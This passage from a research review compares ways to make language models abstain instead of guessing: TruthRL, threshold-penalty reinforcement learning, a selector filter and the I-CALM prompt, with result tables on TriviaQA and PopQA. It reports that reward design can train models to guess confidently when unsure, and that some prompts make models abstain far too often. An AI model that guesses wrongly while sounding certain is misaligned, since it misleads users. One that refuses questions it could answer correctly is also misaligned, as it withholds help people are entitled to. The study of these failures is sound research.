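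The third approach trains a model only to answer correctly and then adds a filter. At matched attempt rates, it was about 1.5 points better than TruthRL on average over three versions of the TruthRL reward. All of that advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, while TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models. The two methods are therefore nearly tied on errors, but only the filter lets someone change the attempt rate later. The models were trained and tested on the same datasets, so the results don't show whether the gains would hold on other datasets.

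Terven and colleagues tested this. Their selector, the copy of Qwen3-14B trained to recognize correct answers, beat a simpler filter on TriviaQA but scored below zero on NQ-Open. They also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model itself to abstain, with a threshold stated in the prompt. The penalty in the reward varied with that threshold in one version and stayed fixed in another. The table gives results per 100 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

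| Method | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 21 |
| Trained to abstain, penalty follows the threshold | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| Trained to abstain, fixed penalty | 32 | 14 | 54 |
| Original model with the selector | 26 | 5 | 69 |

The selector gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the model trained with a penalty that varied with the threshold. Training that model avoided 1.2 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with about 0.75 for skipping at random, so it improved only slightly on the original model's choices. On NQ-Open, every version of the trained model scored below a system that always abstains.

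This isn't strong evidence against reinforcement learning. Each run used only 504 questions, and results varied a lot between runs. The grading was also crude because it required an exact match with a listed answer. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct ones that had been marked wrong. They had chosen the sample partly to include disputed cases, so this isn't the overall rate of grading errors. However, they also used this matching to assign rewards, and penalties for correct answers could teach a model to abstain too much.

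### Stating the payoffs in a prompt

A prompt can shift the balance between precision and coverage without any training. *I-CALM* asks the model for its confidence, tells it that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, and adds five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". Under these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%. If the model abstains, a second prompt makes it guess, which shows which questions it would have got right.

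The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a test with many obscure subjects. The results are calculated from the published attempt rates and error shares.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for an answer | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Request to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 38% | 18% | 44% |

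Compared with the plain request, I-CALM avoided about 3.5 errors for each correct answer lost. The simple request for "I don't know" made the model withhold 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% for I-CALM. With the simple request, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

*I-CALM* argues that the simple request makes models abstain too often. For GPT-5 mini, whether that is true depends on the payoffs. Under the payoffs in I-CALM's own prompt, the simple request scores about 45 points per 100 questions and I-CALM about 34. Under that prompt, the model was in effect instructed to answer only when it was more than 70% confident, but just 64% of its answers were right.

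For GPT-5 mini, the prompts mostly moved the model along a single curve of coverage against precision, and a cutoff on its stated confidence did slightly better at the same attempt rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's results were nearly the same with I-CALM as with a cutoff. Only Llama's curve clearly improved, with 52% of its answers wrong instead of 57%. The effect also appeared on other datasets. Across 15 combinations of model and test, I-CALM led to a smaller share of wrong answers in 14 than a prompt that stated only the payoffs for right and wrong answers, and tied in the other.

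GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions with the full prompt. Removing the request for confidence lowered this to 25%, while removing the payoffs raised it to 76% and removing the principles, to 68%.

### Thresholds that models ignore

The same model hardly responded to the size of the penalty. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only above 99% confidence, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points cut that share to 29%. Since no answer could earn more than 1 point, the model should then have stopped answering, but it still gave about two-thirds of the correct answers it had given before.

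Training on several thresholds didn't fix this. Terven and colleagues trained on thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested on the same 200 TriviaQA questions at these and other thresholds. As the threshold rose from 60% to 95%, the model whose penalty varied with the threshold lowered its attempt rate only from 30% to 25%, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong throughout. The selector's attempt rate fell from 46% to 1% over the same range. The trained model responded almost as little to the change from 60% to 90%, both of which it had seen in training, so unfamiliar thresholds weren't the main problem.

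This may be partly due to how the algorithm compares replies. In this study, a correct answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one −t, where t is the threshold. If all eight sampled replies to a question are answers, changing t shifts all eight rewards by the same amount. A correct answer still earns 1 point more than a wrong one, so the model gets the same training signal at 60% as at 90%. The threshold affects learning only when some replies are abstentions and others are answers.

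Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they varied TruthRL's reward for abstaining. When the reward was −1, the same as for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9, answering should still have a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 5%, but the model's attempt rate dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further changed little. Between −0.5 and +0.5, attempt rates moved by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more when the reward for abstaining was higher.

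In the three CRAG runs by Wei, Yang and colleagues, the attempt rate did fall as expected, from 85% to 66%. Those runs used different questions and gave the model documents, so it isn't clear which result is typical. Either way, a developer who wants a particular attempt rate would have to train several versions and measure them rather than rely on setting the reward.

### What these experiments imply about cause

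Mohamadi and colleagues showed with logic puzzles that the reward used in training can cause guessing, and the TruthRL comparison shows the same for factual questions. A developer can therefore produce a model that guesses even if raters don't prefer confident answers and there is no public leaderboard.

That shows what training can do, but not what a particular company did, because guessing has other possible causes, including fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts and the wording of a prompt. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini left 63% of SimpleQA's questions unanswered. Given a plain request for an answer on PopQA, it left 3% unanswered and got more than half wrong. The PopQA results alone might suggest that OpenAI had trained the model to guess, while the SimpleQA results alone might suggest the opposite.

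The models in the experiments were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones and were trained on a narrow set of questions. Companies mix many tasks and rewards in post-training, so the effect of one reward could be weaker in commercial models, or other training could cancel it. Only a company could run the equivalent test on its own model, by repeating the last stage of training with a different score for "I don't know" and no other changes.
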